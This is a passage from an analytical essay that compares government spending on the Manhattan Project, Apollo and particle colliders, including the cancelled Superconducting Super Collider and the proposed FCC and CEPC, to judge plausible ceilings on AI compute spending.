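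A third rule is to compare peaks with peaks and averages with averages. In a spreadsheet accompanying his study, Dreier calculates that a program with Apollo's share of GDP would have cost $655 billion in the 2020 economy. That is about 3.1% of one year's GDP, or 0.22% a year over 14 years. The Manhattan Project averaged 0.21% a year over five years. Each average is little more than half the project's peak, so comparing it with a developer's most expensive year would make the developer's spending look almost twice as large as it should.

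Dreier's spreadsheet may also explain Cotra's puzzling figure of 3.6% for Apollo's four peak years. Including the earlier Gemini flights and the robotic Moon probes raises the equivalent cost to $717 billion, or about 3.4% of GDP. Cotra may have used a total for the whole lunar effort as the total for its four costliest years.

*How much did the Apollo program cost?*, from The Planetary Society, puts Apollo's cost at $309 billion in 2025 dollars, which approximates what the same rockets and labor would cost today. Dreier's $655 billion, more than twice as much, is the amount that would take up the same share of today's economy, which has grown several-fold since the 1960s. The GDP-based figure is more relevant to a spending ceiling, provided that willingness to pay grows with income.

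A government project's share of GDP also depends on which budget figure is used. The Planetary Society's *Historical NASA Budget Dataset* separates what the White House requested, what Congress appropriated, what NASA obligated by signing contracts, and what it paid out. These figures can differ by hundreds of millions of dollars in a year. Requests are the least suitable for estimating a spending limit, because Congress may reject them.

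### How the spending rose and fell

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| From approval to the costliest year | About two years (1942 to 1944) | About five years (1961 to 1966) |
| Years above half the peak | Two or three | At least six (1964 to 1969) |
| Decline | Down about two-thirds in two years | Down about a third in three years |

The Manhattan Project spent most of its money on factories. According to Wellerstein's figures, 73% went into plant and 27% into operations. The uranium works at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, accounted for 63% of the total and the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, for 21%. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, accounted for 4%.

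The Army built these plants at full scale before it knew which would work. It pursued uranium and plutonium at the same time, and at Oak Ridge it spent roughly $500 million on each of two rival methods of enriching uranium. When spending peaked in mid-1944, one of the two enrichment plants was breaking down and the other still lacked a usable filter. An early estimate had put the project's cost through 1944 at $148 million, about a fifteenth of the final cost. Spending fell after construction because the plants cost less to run than to build.

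Apollo's costs peaked before the landings for much the same reason. By 1966 NASA had designed the rockets and spacecraft and was moving on to building and flying them, which cost less. This pattern is typical of large development projects, so a fall in spending after the peak does not by itself show that the funders lost interest.

NASA's total budget fell even further. In 2025 dollars, it went from $70 billion in fiscal 1964 to $43 billion in fiscal 1969, which ended three weeks before the first landing. Apollo accounts for most of the decline after 1966. By 1969, NASA's annual appropriation had fallen by $1.2 billion in the prices of the time, and Apollo's annual costs had fallen by $0.9 billion.

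NASA needed a new program about the size of Apollo to keep its budget level, but neither the Johnson administration nor Congress would fund one. For fiscal 1967, the agency wanted $450 million for Apollo Applications, a plan to use Apollo hardware for longer missions. The administration, which was trying to limit total spending during the Vietnam War, allocated $80 million. For fiscal 1968, Congress granted Apollo $2.50 billion of the $2.55 billion requested, but cut Apollo Applications by 31% and gave nothing to a planned Mars probe.

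The decline continued after the landings. NASA stated in its 1973 budget proposal that Apollo had achieved its objectives and needed no more money. From 1974 to 1986, the agency's total budget stayed between $22 billion and $25 billion in 2025 dollars, about a third of its peak.

### War and rivalry

Neither program reached the point where its funders refused to pay more. In February 1944 the leaders of Congress gave the War Department what Stine calls a "blank check" for the Manhattan Project, without knowing what it was for. The Planetary Society notes that Apollo also received money when it needed it. The 0.4% peak is therefore what the work cost, and a lower bound on what the government would have paid. This makes it less useful as a spending ceiling, though a government under less pressure might well stop sooner.

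The Manhattan Project's cost was easy to absorb because it was a small part of wartime spending. The United States spent about $288 billion on the Second World War, and the bomb accounted for less than 1% of that. In 1996 dollars, the project cost about $20 billion through August 1945, according to Brookings, compared with $64 billion for tanks and $31.5 billion for conventional bombs, mines and grenades.

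Stine's third case, federal energy research after the oil shocks of the 1970s, involved no military rival. President Carter called the energy crisis the "moral equivalent of war," and federal spending on energy technology rose quickly, peaking at 0.1% of GDP in 1980. That was a quarter of the share the Manhattan Project and Apollo each reached. Stine attributes the difference partly to the weaker threat and partly to unclear goals. Private companies were also supposed to buy the resulting technology, so falling oil prices weakened the case for it.

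Dreier (2026) estimates in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* that Apollo cost about $290 billion in 2025 dollars up to the first landing, while Artemis, the current American program to return astronauts to the Moon, will have cost about $105 billion by the same point. Artemis started with far more existing technology, which explains some of the gap. Congress also funded Apollo more generously because it had a deadline and a Soviet competitor.

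US nuclear weapons after 1945 are the clearest example of rivalry sustaining high spending for decades. Carey's footnote puts this spending at 4.5% of GDP for several years after the Manhattan Project. But that figure multiplies nuclear weapons' average share of defense spending from 1947 to 1952 (30%) by defense's share of GDP in 1952 alone (15%), when Korean War spending was high. Defense averaged about 6.5% of GDP over those six years, which puts nuclear weapons at about 2%.

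The share stayed near that level through the Cold War. About 30% of American military spending from 1940 to 1991 went to nuclear weapons and the aircraft and missiles that delivered them, according to StrategyPage's *Procurement* (2003). Military spending averaged roughly 7% of GDP during the Cold War, so the nuclear part was again about 2%, five times the Manhattan Project's peak-year share. The arms race also had no end point like the Moon landing. The United States eventually produced 745 metric tons of highly enriched uranium and 103.5 metric tons of plutonium, according to NTI, a nonproliferation group.

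However, the 2% includes delivery systems, which the Manhattan Project's 0.4% does not. Wellerstein notes that delivery systems made up most of Cold War nuclear spending, so the comparable part, the warheads and the material for them, averaged less than 1% of GDP.

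## Reading a plateau: particle accelerators from the cyclotron to the Large Hadron Collider

The Manhattan Project and Apollo both ended soon after their costs peaked. Governments have funded particle accelerators continuously since the 1940s, at a far smaller share of GDP, and for most of that time yearly spending has grown little. Accelerators show what happens to a field when its funding levels off while its machines keep getting more expensive.

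### Why higher energy needed larger machines

An accelerator uses electric fields to speed up charged particles, such as protons, and smashes them into a target or into each other. Some of the collision energy turns into new particles, and heavier particles take more energy to make. Physicists measure this energy in electron volts. A GeV is a billion electron volts, and a TeV is a trillion.

Most large accelerators are rings in which magnets bend the particles' path. In a proton collider, the maximum energy is proportional to the bending radius times the strength of the magnets (Zimmermann, 2018, *Future Colliders for Particle Physics*). Ernest Lawrence's first practical cyclotron, in 1932, was 32 centimeters across and accelerated protons to 1.22 million electron volts. CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is 9 kilometers across and has accelerated protons to 6.5 trillion electron volts (TeV).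 Zimmermann credits better technology for energy growing about five-million-fold while diameter grew only about 28,000-fold.

### The Livingston chart

M. Stanley Livingston, who built early cyclotrons with Lawrence, plotted the energy of each new accelerator against the year it began operating. The chart appeared in his 1954 book, according to Symmetry's *Livingston plot*. On a logarithmic scale, the record-setting machines lay close to a straight line, with beam energy rising tenfold every six years.

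The line stayed straight because physicists replaced each technique when it became too expensive to push further. Strong focusing kept beams narrow, which allowed smaller magnets. Superconducting magnets, which Fermilab near Chicago first used in its Tevatron, produced stronger fields with less electricity. Colliding two beams head-on made the largest difference, because a particle that hits a stationary target wastes most of its energy pushing the debris forward. To match the LHC's design energy of 14 TeV with a stationary target, a beam would need about 10¹⁷ electron volts, roughly 14,000 times the energy of each LHC beam. These advances did not lift records far above the trend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2020) found no jump equal to more than ten years of earlier progress.

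The growth rate depends on which energy the chart shows. *High Energy Colliders* converts each collider's energy to the beam energy a stationary-target machine would need to match it, and finds 33-fold growth per decade over six decades. That is only about sixfold growth per decade in collision energy, because collision energy grows with the square root of beam energy when the target is stationary. *High-energy Particle Colliders* (Shiltsev, 2014) finds that, for colliders alone, collision energy rose tenfold per decade until the early 1990s, then more slowly.

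The Tevatron reached 1.8 TeV in the late 1980s. If the record had then grown tenfold per decade, it would have passed 14 TeV, the LHC's design energy, before 2000. The LHC did not start until 2008, and no machine has surpassed it since. Even sixfold growth per decade from the LHC's planned start in 2005 would have put the record above 500 TeV by now. In 2000, *Prospects for Colliders and Collider Physics to the 1 PeV Energy Scale* sketched how colliders might reach about 1,000 TeV if physicists were "adequately funded," but they did not receive that funding.

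When growth in collision energy slowed, many laboratories turned to "particle factories," which produce huge numbers of collisions at lower energies. According to Shiltsev, the rate of collisions that colliders can deliver has improved more than a millionfold in 50 years. The chart tracks only energy, so its bend exaggerates the slowdown in the field as a whole.

### What the machines cost

Construction costs in the table are in 2025 dollars. The costs of the American machines from 1960 on come from *Risks and Benefits of Building the Superconducting Super Collider* (Webre 1988), a Congressional Budget Office study of a larger machine that Congress later canceled.

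| Machine | First operation | Cost, $ millions of 2025 | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence's first practical cyclotron | 1932 | About 0.02 | Roughly $1,000 at the time |
| Lawrence's 184-inch cyclotron | 1946 | 21 | Rockefeller Foundation grant only |
| Brookhaven's Alternating Gradient Synchrotron | 1960 | 860 | Construction, without research and development |
| Stanford Linear Accelerator | 1966 | 1,300 | Same |
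| Fermilab's proton synchrotron | 1972 | 1,900 | Same |
| Tevatron, added to the Fermilab ring | 1983 to 1986 | 930 | Includes research, development and a detector |
| LEP, CERN's electron-positron collider | 1989 | 2,000 | Materials and contracts, without CERN staff |
| LHC, narrow accounting | 2008 | 5,700 | Same |
| LHC, full accounting | 2008 | 9,000 to 15,000 | Includes staff, research and overhead |

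The two LHC rows differ because European laboratories usually count only what they pay outside suppliers, whereas US agencies also count staff, design, research and reserves. Shiltsev (2014), in *A Phenomenological Cost Model for High Energy Particle Accelerators*, reports that the same project costs 2 to 2.5 times as much under US accounting. The narrow figure, 4.6 billion Swiss francs or about $4 billion, comes from CERN (2010), and the full figure is Shiltsev's estimate. Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb, historians of the canceled American project, likewise put the LHC near $10 billion when they include labor and equipment that other countries donated.

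Accelerator costs rose much more slowly than collision energy. Zimmermann calculates that CERN's Proton Synchrotron of 1959 cost about 60 million francs per GeV of collision energy and the LHC about 0.3 million, both in 2008 prices. The cost per GeV fell 200-fold while collision energy rose about 1,900-fold, so the LHC cost roughly ten times as much as the Proton Synchrotron. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper technology accounts for about 70% of the growth in energy and higher spending for the other 30%. This somewhat overstates the contribution of technology, because the LHC reused a tunnel and several smaller accelerators.

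Shiltsev's cost model, fitted to 17 large accelerators that had been built or carefully estimated, gives a similar picture. In billions of 2014 dollars, a machine with superconducting magnets costs about:

2 × √(tunnel length ÷ 10 km) + 2 × √(energy ÷ 1 TeV) + 2 × √(power ÷ 100 MW)

For the LHC, the model's three terms are $3.3 billion for 27 km of tunnel, $7.5 billion for a collision energy of 14 TeV and $1.3 billion for 40 megawatts of power, for a total of about $12 billion to build the machine from scratch. Quadrupling all three inputs would only double the cost. The model is accurate to about 30%, which is too rough to show exactly how much CERN saved by reusing its tunnel and injectors.

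Builders often underestimated these costs. Webre found that the first stage of the Tevatron, which added superconducting magnets to Fermilab's ring, cost 64% more than first estimated, after adjusting for inflation. The cost of the magnets alone rose from $13.5 million to $38.3 million, unadjusted. The second stage, which turned the ring into a collider, exceeded its estimate by 121%, partly because Fermilab redesigned its antiproton source after CERN found a better method. Two other American machines of the 1980s had little or no overrun, which brought the average overrun down to 46%.

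### Yearly budgets

| Budget | Year | Yearly amount | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| US high-energy physics | 1970 | $660 million in 1988 dollars | 0.023% of US GDP |
| US high-energy physics | 1975 | About $350 million in 1988 dollars | 0.010% |
| US high-energy physics | 1988 | $600 million | 0.011% |
| CERN | 1988 | $534 million | About 0.009% of its members' GDP |
| CERN members' contributions | 2026 | 1.23 billion francs, about $1.5 billion | About 0.006% |
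| World particle physics | 2014 | About $3 billion | 0.004% of world GDP |

The American budget was 10% lower in 1988 than in 1970 after inflation, though it had dipped much lower in between. Its share of GDP halved because the economy grew. A budget that stays flat in constant dollars shrinks as a share of a growing economy, so a forecaster who expresses the limit as a fixed share of GDP will overestimate later budgets.

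CERN's plateau has lasted longer. Its 1988 budget was about 800 million francs, or roughly 1.2 billion at today's Swiss prices. For 2026, CERN lists contributions of 1.23 billion francs from its 25 member states. Contributions rise with a cost index, which added only 0.27% in 2018, according to CERN's *Final Budget 2018*.

Individual machines came to cost more than a year of these budgets. Fermilab's synchrotron cost about as much as all of American particle physics spent in 15 months at the 1970 rate. The LHC, counting all its costs, took two to four years of the world's particle physics budget.

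### How CERN paid for the LHC

CERN had already built LEP on a constant budget. Herwig Schopper, CERN's director-general for most of the 1980s, said in a talk there that it was the laboratory's first project funded this way. CERN also chose the size of LEP's tunnel with the LHC in mind, so it did not have to pay for another 27-kilometer tunnel later.

Physicists began discussing the LHC at a workshop in 1984, and CERN's members approved it ten years later. Money was so tight in 1994 that the plan was to build the collider in two stages, which CERN Courier (2008) called "a terrible thing to do." Under that plan, the full machine would have been ready in 2008.

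Then Germany demanded a cut in its dues. The demand threatened the schedule and, with it, £320 million of promised American support, according to Times Higher Education's *Collider slides off course* (1996). The settlement of December 1996 reduced every member's dues by 7.5% to 9.3% from the levels foreseen in 1994. Yet CERN also decided to build the LHC in a single stage by 2005, for 2.6 billion francs. Physics Today's *CERN Council Decides to Build LHC Now—and Pay for It Later* (1997) describes how it planned to manage both:

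- It spread payments through 2008, three years past the planned completion, and took out bank loans when it needed them.
- The United States tentatively committed $530 million, of which about $200 million was for the accelerator and the rest for detectors. Japan committed about $90 million, and Canada, India, Russia and Israel also contributed.
- CERN cut salaries by 2.5% in exchange for extra leave, and planned to shrink its staff by 30% over ten years.
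- It closed two successful experimental facilities and scheduled LEP's shutdown, leaving several years with little new physics.

Foreign money filled a gap in CERN's budget and allowed it to avoid a slower plan. The single-stage plan was also cheaper overall because it avoided a second round of installation.

The LHC's budget had no reserve for unexpected costs. In 2001 CERN disclosed extra costs of roughly 30%, according to Physics Today. Roger Cashmore, one of CERN's directors, said an American laboratory would have added 40% to the base price from the start, according to Physics World's *Collider costs shake CERN*. CERN responded by moving money and staff from other work to the LHC, delaying the start to 2007 and extending repayment to 2010, as CERN Courier reported. The collider started in 2008, the year the original two-stage plan would have finished. By 2009 its cost had risen from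 2.8 billion francs to more than 4.3 billion, according to Riordan and colleagues.

### Fewer, slower and more international

A simple equation describes what a laboratory on a fixed budget can build:

cost of the machine = yearly budget × share spent on building it × years of payment + outside contributions

CERN's budget was about 1 billion francs a year. A third of that over 13 years is 4.3 billion, about what the LHC cost excluding staff and donated equipment. When the yearly budget cannot grow, a more expensive machine requires a larger share of the budget, more years or more outside money, and CERN used all three.

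Raising the share means closing other projects. By Shiltsev's count, the number of operating colliders fell from nine in the early 1990s to five in the early 2010s. *Modern and Future Colliders* (2020) counts seven, so the decline has not been steady, but most of the seven are small machines that operate at lower energies, and only the LHC operates at the highest energies.

Running existing machines also leaves less money for building new ones. In the United States, yearly construction spending on high-energy physics fell by 78% between 1970 and 1988, while spending on operations and equipment rose by 29%. A field can therefore lose most of its capacity to build new machines even if its total budget is stable.

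Spreading a collider's cost over more years means a longer wait for the machine. Congress approved Fermilab's first ring in 1967, and it was running by 1972. The LHC took 14 years from first approval to first beam, after a decade of preparation. The pattern continues with the upgrade that will increase the LHC's collision rate. CERN is building it within a constant budget and with no additional money from members, according to *Resources planning and controlling* (Pokorska, 2024).

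Laboratories had traditionally shared the cost of detectors but paid for their own accelerators, until outside governments began contributing to accelerators too. Martha Krebs, who directed energy research at the US Department of Energy, explained the American contribution to the LHC by saying that the world would build "only one new accelerator at a time." Outside contributions bring in more money but depend on governments with no lasting obligation to the laboratory. Science|Business reported in *Trump budget cuts hit CERN and other global science partnerships* that the White House proposed cutting American support for CERN in its 2026 budget.

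### Could governments have paid more?

The United States could clearly have spent more on particle physics. The field took 0.023% of GDP in 1970, a few years after Apollo alone had taken nearly 0.4%. Webre's figures imply that federal spending on basic research rose by more than 60% after inflation between 1970 and 1988, but Congress chose to spend the additional money on other fields. High-energy physics' share of the total fell from 11.9% to 6.6% over that period, while the life sciences' share rose from 36% to 47%.

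Webre suggests that one reason may be that Congress thought particle physics was less likely to produce useful results within a few decades. The field was also expensive for its size, since it had about 3% of the country's scientists but received more than 6% of its basic research money.

In Europe, budget pressure was real but the sums were small. In 1996 Germany demanded an 8.5% cut, citing the cost of reunification. If it paid about a fifth of CERN's budget, as it does now, the cut was worth some 16 million francs a year, which was negligible for an economy of its size. Times Higher Education reported that other delegates suspected Germany mainly wanted to reduce public spending before the launch of the euro. Either way, the German government was ranking CERN against its other commitments. Britain had made a similar assessment in 1984, when the Kendrew inquiry examined whether its CERN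 membership was worthwhile.

CERN's governing council routinely weighs CERN's spending against other research, because its delegates represent national science ministries that fund both. Riordan and colleagues write that the LHC proposal had to accommodate those interests to win approval. They credit this process with helping the collider survive, because it settled other scientists' objections early. The same process makes a large increase in CERN's budget unlikely.

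Physicists now treat the result as a limit. Shiltsev assumes that the world will keep spending $3 billion a year on the field and that one machine can take at most a third of that for a decade, which gives a maximum of about $10 billion. *Considerations On Energy Frontier Colliders After LHC* (2017) reaches the same number by assuming that the world can afford what the LHC cost. Both calculations extrapolate from past spending, so they can't show how much governments would pay if they valued the physics more.

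The level of this plateau is of little use as a ceiling for AI spending. As a share of US GDP, one leading developer's yearly compute spending is already more than ten times what American particle physics received in 1988. The accelerator record is more useful for judging what would happen if AI budgets stopped growing. Developers could still enlarge their biggest training runs for some years by canceling smaller projects, pooling money and training for longer, and cheaper computation would add to the gains.

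## Reading a cancellation: the Superconducting Super Collider

While CERN was planning the LHC, the United States started building a larger collider, the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC), near Waxahachie, Texas. It would have collided protons at 40 TeV, almost three times the LHC's design energy, in a tunnel 54 miles around. President Reagan endorsed the project in January 1987. By the time Congress canceled it in October 1993, its expected cost had doubled. The federal government and Texas had already spent more than $2 billion, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Looking Back* (1993).

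### How the cost estimate doubled

The Department of Energy estimated that the original plan would cost $4.4 billion in constant 1988 dollars, or $5.3 billion "as spent," which adds up each year's payments at that year's prices. Both figures cover the accelerator, its detectors, research and start-up. In the schedule that Webre reproduces, the average dollar is spent about five years after 1988, so inflation of 4% a year accounts for the difference.

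| Date | Estimate, as spent | Main reasons for the increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | $5.3 billion | First estimate |
| 1989 | $5.9 billion | Probably inflation from a later start |
| January 1990 | $7.2 billion | Wider magnets, stronger injector, higher labor costs |
| January 1991 | $8.25 billion | Further technical changes and a review of construction costs |
| Mid-1993 | More than $11 billion | Slower funding, and items left out of the 1991 figure |

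Sources disagree about why the cost estimate rose from $4.4 billion to $5.9 billion. Physics Today's *Trying Times* attributed the increase to detectors and start-up costs, but Webre's breakdown shows that the $4.4 billion already included them. The Los Angeles Times (1991) attributed it to inflation, a more plausible explanation because Congress had postponed construction.

The next increase came mainly from a redesign. During the half hour it took to fill the ring, protons would have to circle it about ten million times without hitting the wall of the beam pipe. The original designers had made the pipe only 4 centimeters wide to save money. After simulating the beams and testing prototype magnets, the SSC's staff widened it to 5 centimeters, which meant more superconducting cable in each of the ring's thousands of magnets. They also doubled the energy at which protons entered the main ring,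 to make the beams easier to control.

Physics Today put the cost of the wider magnets at $300 million, the stronger injector at $288 million and the bypass tunnels around the detectors at $230 million. Energy Secretary James Watkins had insisted on a total of $5.9 billion, and his deputy said the department would build the collider for that sum or not at all. Just over a year later, the department adopted a baseline of $8.25 billion and moved completion from 1996 to 1999.

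The table compares Webre's breakdown of the original estimate with the 1991 baseline from *Super Collider Is Over Budget and Behind Schedule* (1993), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

| Component | Original estimate, $ millions of 1988 | 1991 baseline, $ millions of 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Superconducting magnets | 1,068 | 2,040 |
| Other accelerator systems | 451 | 1,128 |
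| Tunnels and buildings | 614 | 1,073 |
| Separate engineering and management | 512 | 248 |
| Research and start-up | 446 | 875 |
| Detectors and computers | 719 | 760 |
| Contingency | 565 | 843 (as spent) |
| Allowance for inflation | 945 | 1,282 |
| Total, as spent | 5,320 | 8,249 |

The baseline counts most engineering and design under individual components, so the first two rows somewhat exaggerate the growth in hardware costs. The detector figure barely rose because the department left about $500 million of detector costs out of the baseline.

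A forecaster could have come close to the 1991 figure using cost overruns on past accelerators. In 1988 Webre raised the department's estimate by 46%, the average overrun on American machines of the 1980s, and got $6.4 billion in 1988 dollars. With the department's allowance for inflation, that is about $7.8 billion in as-spent dollars, 6% below the 1991 baseline. The match was partly luck, because the overruns behind that average varied widely.

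The last figure comes from Rezendes (1993), in *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion*, testimony by a GAO director. Rezendes added $1.2 billion of omitted costs to the $8.25 billion, along with at least $1.6 billion for a slower schedule. The omitted costs were:

- $543 million for detectors
- about $400 million to run the injector accelerators before the main ring was ready
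- $118 million for the department's own project office
- $185 million for land and infrastructure, which Texas was paying for

The department had traditionally left such items out of accelerator estimates and had disclosed examples in 1991. Adding them made the accounting more complete but did not mean the machine had become more expensive. After the cancellation, the Department of Energy's *FY 1995 Congressional Budget Request* put the revised cost at $10 billion to $11 billion, with completion in 2002.

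### How a yearly limit raises the total

A large project has fixed costs, such as administrative staff, offices and utilities, that continue for as long as construction lasts. Only the money left after paying them advances the work:

years to finish = remaining work ÷ (yearly budget − yearly fixed costs)

total cost = yearly budget × years to finish

Suppose a project has $3 billion of work left and fixed costs of $200 million a year. With $800 million a year, it finishes in five years for $4 billion. With $400 million a year, it takes 15 years and costs $6 billion, so halving the annual budget triples the time and raises the total cost by half.

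Inflation makes this worse if the limit stays the same in current dollars. At 4% inflation, the project would never finish, because fixed costs would absorb the entire $400 million after about 18 years, with little more than half the work done.

The SSC's original schedule called for about $3.1 billion from fiscal 1990 through 1993, but Congress appropriated about $1.5 billion. For fiscal 1993, it provided $517 million of the $650 million requested. According to GAO, the project director expected the $133 million shortfall to add about $50 million to the total cost if Congress made it up the following year. Otherwise, the director expected it to add $200 million and delay the project by six months.

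In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a tighter limit. The table compares it with two others that the SSC Laboratory analyzed.

| Federal funding | Added construction time | Added cost, as spent |
|---|---|---|
| At most $650 million a year | 18 months | $570 million |
| Clinton's plan: $640 million in 1994, $551 million to $591 million in 1995–97, $812 million in 1998 | 3 years | $1.6 billion to $2.4 billion |
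| At most $550 million a year | Never finished | No limit |

The Department of Energy's *FY 1994 Congressional Budget Request* estimated that Clinton's plan would add $2 billion to the collider's cost, accurate to within 20%. Part of that increase was only inflation, because the department would make later payments in dollars that were worth less. The estimate may also have been too low. The GAO's *Superconducting Super Collider Cost and Schedule* (Rezendes 1993) warned that the plan required large budget increases after 1997, and that the collider might never be finished if funding stayed near its 1995–97 level.

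The two fixed limits are based on the assumption that the laboratory would not change how it built the machine. A department official said managers could rearrange the work to suit a smaller budget if they knew about it in advance, but only up to a point.

Clinton told the House Appropriations Committee of his "continuing support" for the project in his *Letter to Representative William H. Natcher on the Superconducting Super Collider* (1993). Yet his administration's spending limit, which reduced spending in the next few years, accounted for more than half of the increase in the project's estimated total cost from $8.25 billion to $11 billion. Opponents in Congress could then cite the higher total as a reason to cancel.

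The SSC depended on a new appropriation each year, whereas CERN could borrow to keep building the LHC. In January 1993 the energy secretary recommended that Congress grant the remaining $5.5 billion of federal money all at once, but Congress did not.

### The missing foreign money

The 1991 baseline relied on $1.7 billion from other countries. By the end of fiscal 1992, the Department of Energy had received about $15 million in pledges, labor and materials from India, Russia and China, according to GAO's *Foreign Contributions to the Superconducting Super Collider* (1992). In January 1993 the department told Congress it was confident of only $400 million by 1999, which meant American taxpayers would have to cover the other $1.3 billion.

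Webre had warned in 1988 that the department expected more money from abroad than other countries' particle physics budgets could provide. Europe was already paying for CERN's colliders. The Reagan administration had also promoted the SSC as a way to restore American leadership in the field, which gave other governments little reason to pay for it. Raddick, reporting on a 2001 panel of people involved in the project, adds that Europeans and Japanese could not tell whether it was a national or an international venture.

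Japan was the only likely source of a large contribution. In early 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary circulated a draft letter from Clinton asking the Japanese prime minister for $1 billion. The National Security Council objected that the request might seem to put the SSC ahead of Japanese aid to Russia, according to memos that Riordan (2016) describes. Clinton never sent the letter. The money would have closed most of the gap, and Riordan thinks it might have saved the project.

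### Why Congress canceled it

According to GAO (1994), Congress cancelled the collider because of rising costs, reports of poor management and concern about the federal deficit. People involved in the project still disagree about how much each mattered.

Thomas Kirk, a physicist who worked on the SSC from its design to its closure, told the 2001 panel that the cost increase had not caused the cancellation, since other large physics projects had doubled in cost during design and still obtained the money to finish. The LHC partly supports him, because CERN completed it even though its cost rose by more than half. But David Goldston, an aide to one of the SSC's main opponents in the House, said that repeated increases had made the project look out of control.

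The SSC had management problems, though their effect on costs is uncertain. Its main contractor, a consortium of universities, had to install a system for comparing costs and progress with the plan. GAO found that the consortium gave this low priority and did not expect a usable projection until July 1993, more than four years after it won the contract. By August 1992, the subcontractor for tunnels and buildings was 51% over budget on the work it had done. If that trend continued, it would overrun its $1.25 billion contract by $630 million.

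The department replied that it was too early to project trends. Rezendes cited a study of more than 400 military programs, none of which had improved its cost performance after the first 15% of spending, but this subcontract had reached only 11%. A department study later found that the SSC was about 20% complete and had used about 20% of its baseline budget, which suggests the work as a whole was close to budget. *The Superconducting Super Collider* (Thomas, 2025), a guide to interviews with participants, reports that George Brown, who chaired the House science committee and supported the SSC, thought complaints about management had influenced few members.

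The deficit and the 1992 election better explain the timing. In 1989 the House had voted 331 to 92 to go ahead, and in August 1992 the Senate still voted 62 to 32 against limiting the SSC's funds, according to Voteview's *102nd Congress > Senate > Vote 446* (1992). Many new House members then won election on promises to cut spending, and 81 of the 113 new members who voted on the SSC in October 1993 opposed it. One said that voting no would show they were serious about waste. Canceling the project saved nothing immediately, because Congress gave the Department of Energy the $640 million it had requested for that year and told it to use the money to shut the project down.

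Congress continued to fund the space station, which cost far more and had many of the same problems. AIP pointed out that the station supported more jobs in more places. Seven states had been finalists for the SSC, and most of the others lost interest once the department chose Texas. An SSC spokesman said the collider was big enough to be visible but supported too few jobs to protect it.

The end of the Cold War had also weakened the case for outdoing other countries in basic science. GAO's *Super Collider* (1993) reported that the machine would bring no direct national security benefits. Riordan's earlier account, *The Demise of the Superconducting Super Collider* (2000), emphasized this change and the pressure to reduce the deficit.

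Physicists in other fields feared for their own budgets. Webre had calculated that construction would take 13% of federal spending on basic research in the physical sciences for five years if the total did not grow. Several prominent physicists testified or wrote against the project. Philip Anderson, the best known of them, later dismissed the idea that his testimony had been decisive as "mythology". However, Goldston thought such objections influenced Congress.

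### Was it too expensive for one country?

Riordan's view changed after the Clinton library released the memos about Japan in 2014. He concluded that the SSC was "just too large and too expensive" for one nation to pursue mainly on its own. He argues that a collider with half the energy, or an extension of Fermilab costing about $1 billion, would probably have survived.

The spending record contradicts this conclusion if "too expensive" means more than the country could afford. The SSC's largest construction appropriation was $517 million in fiscal 1993, about 0.0076% of GDP. Apollo's share in its peak year was 50 times as large, which in 1993 would have been about $26 billion, enough to pay for the entire SSC twice. Adding the rest of the department's particle physics budget to the SSC appropriation brings the total to 0.017% of GDP, a smaller share than the field received in 1970.

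Riordan's argument is more convincing as a claim about politics. A few thousand physicists had too little influence to defend a project of this size every year against others that served more people. Its size also raised its cost. Fermilab already had the staff and equipment to build colliders, but the department could not give it a project worth over $5 billion without letting other states compete. Riordan and his co-authors estimate that starting a new laboratory in Texas added about $2 billion to the cost, while the department's estimates ranged from $495 million to $1.03 billion.

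The memos are weaker evidence. They show that the White House put aid to Russia ahead of asking Japan for money, but not that the United States could not pay. There is some evidence that a smaller machine would have fared better. The administration's 1994 budget included $36 million to start building the B-Factory, a much smaller collider that Stanford's accelerator laboratory later completed.

The SSC is therefore weak evidence of how much a country could spend on AI. It does show that funders can cancel a project that takes only a tiny share of GDP if it has few supporters and no revenue. Money already spent may not protect such a project. GAO's *Concerns About the Superconducting Super Collider* (1992) predicted that Congress would become more likely to continue funding the SSC as its investment grew, even if costs rose and foreign money did not arrive, but Congress canceled it eighteen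 months later.

### What followed for American particle physics

The department estimated that closing the project would cost $568 million, according to GAO's *Federal Research* (1994). That estimate did not include the $539 million refund that Texas demanded.

Particle physics kept its ordinary budget after the cancellation but lost the roughly $500 million a year that the SSC had brought in, which Congress did not transfer to other work in the field. The Department of Energy's *FY 1995 Congressional Budget Request* shows $606 million for the rest of the field in fiscal 1993, $618 million in 1994 and a request for $622 million in 1995, which was slightly less than the field needed to keep up with inflation.

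The United States also lost its leading position in the field, which Riordan says had been weakening for more than a decade. CERN stepped up its design work on the LHC after the cancellation, and American physicists joined the project. The United States tentatively committed $530 million to it, about what Congress had given the SSC in fiscal 1993 alone.

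## Cases still undecided: CERN's Future Circular Collider and China's proposed collider

Since Congress canceled the SSC in 1993, no government has started building a collider more powerful than the LHC. Physicists have spent more than a decade planning two possible successors, CERN's Future Circular Collider (FCC) and China's Circular Electron Positron Collider (CEPC). Neither has been approved, so their estimated costs are not evidence of what governments will pay. But the debate over them shows whether the plateau in particle physics spending still holds, and forecasters have to decide how to treat undecided projects like these.

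### Two similar designs

Both projects would begin with a "Higgs factory," a machine that collides electrons with positrons, their antimatter counterparts, to make large numbers of Higgs bosons. Physicists at the LHC discovered this particle in 2012, confirming that a field filling the universe gives fundamental particles their mass. In each project, a proton collider could later replace the Higgs factory in the same tunnel.

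| | FCC | CEPC |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 90.7 km, under France and Switzerland | About 100 km (53.6 km in the 2016 design) |
| Cost of first stage | 15.3 billion francs, about $19 billion | 36 billion to 40 billion yuan, about $5 billion to $6 billion |
| Second stage | Protons at about 85 TeV | Protons, energy not settled |
| Next decision | CERN Council, by 2028 | Resubmission to Chinese planners in 2030 |

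The first stage of the FCC would run for 15 years and produce about 2.7 million Higgs bosons, according to CERN Courier's *CERN Council updates the European Strategy* (2026). Physics World reports that physicists could then measure the particle's properties about ten times as accurately as with the LHC.

The proton stage would not start until 2073. The *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025) lowers its planned energy from 100 TeV in the 2018 design to 85 TeV, because it assumes a shorter ring and weaker magnets. The proton stage would therefore reach six times the LHC's design energy 65 years after the LHC started, whereas collider energies used to grow sixfold in about a decade.

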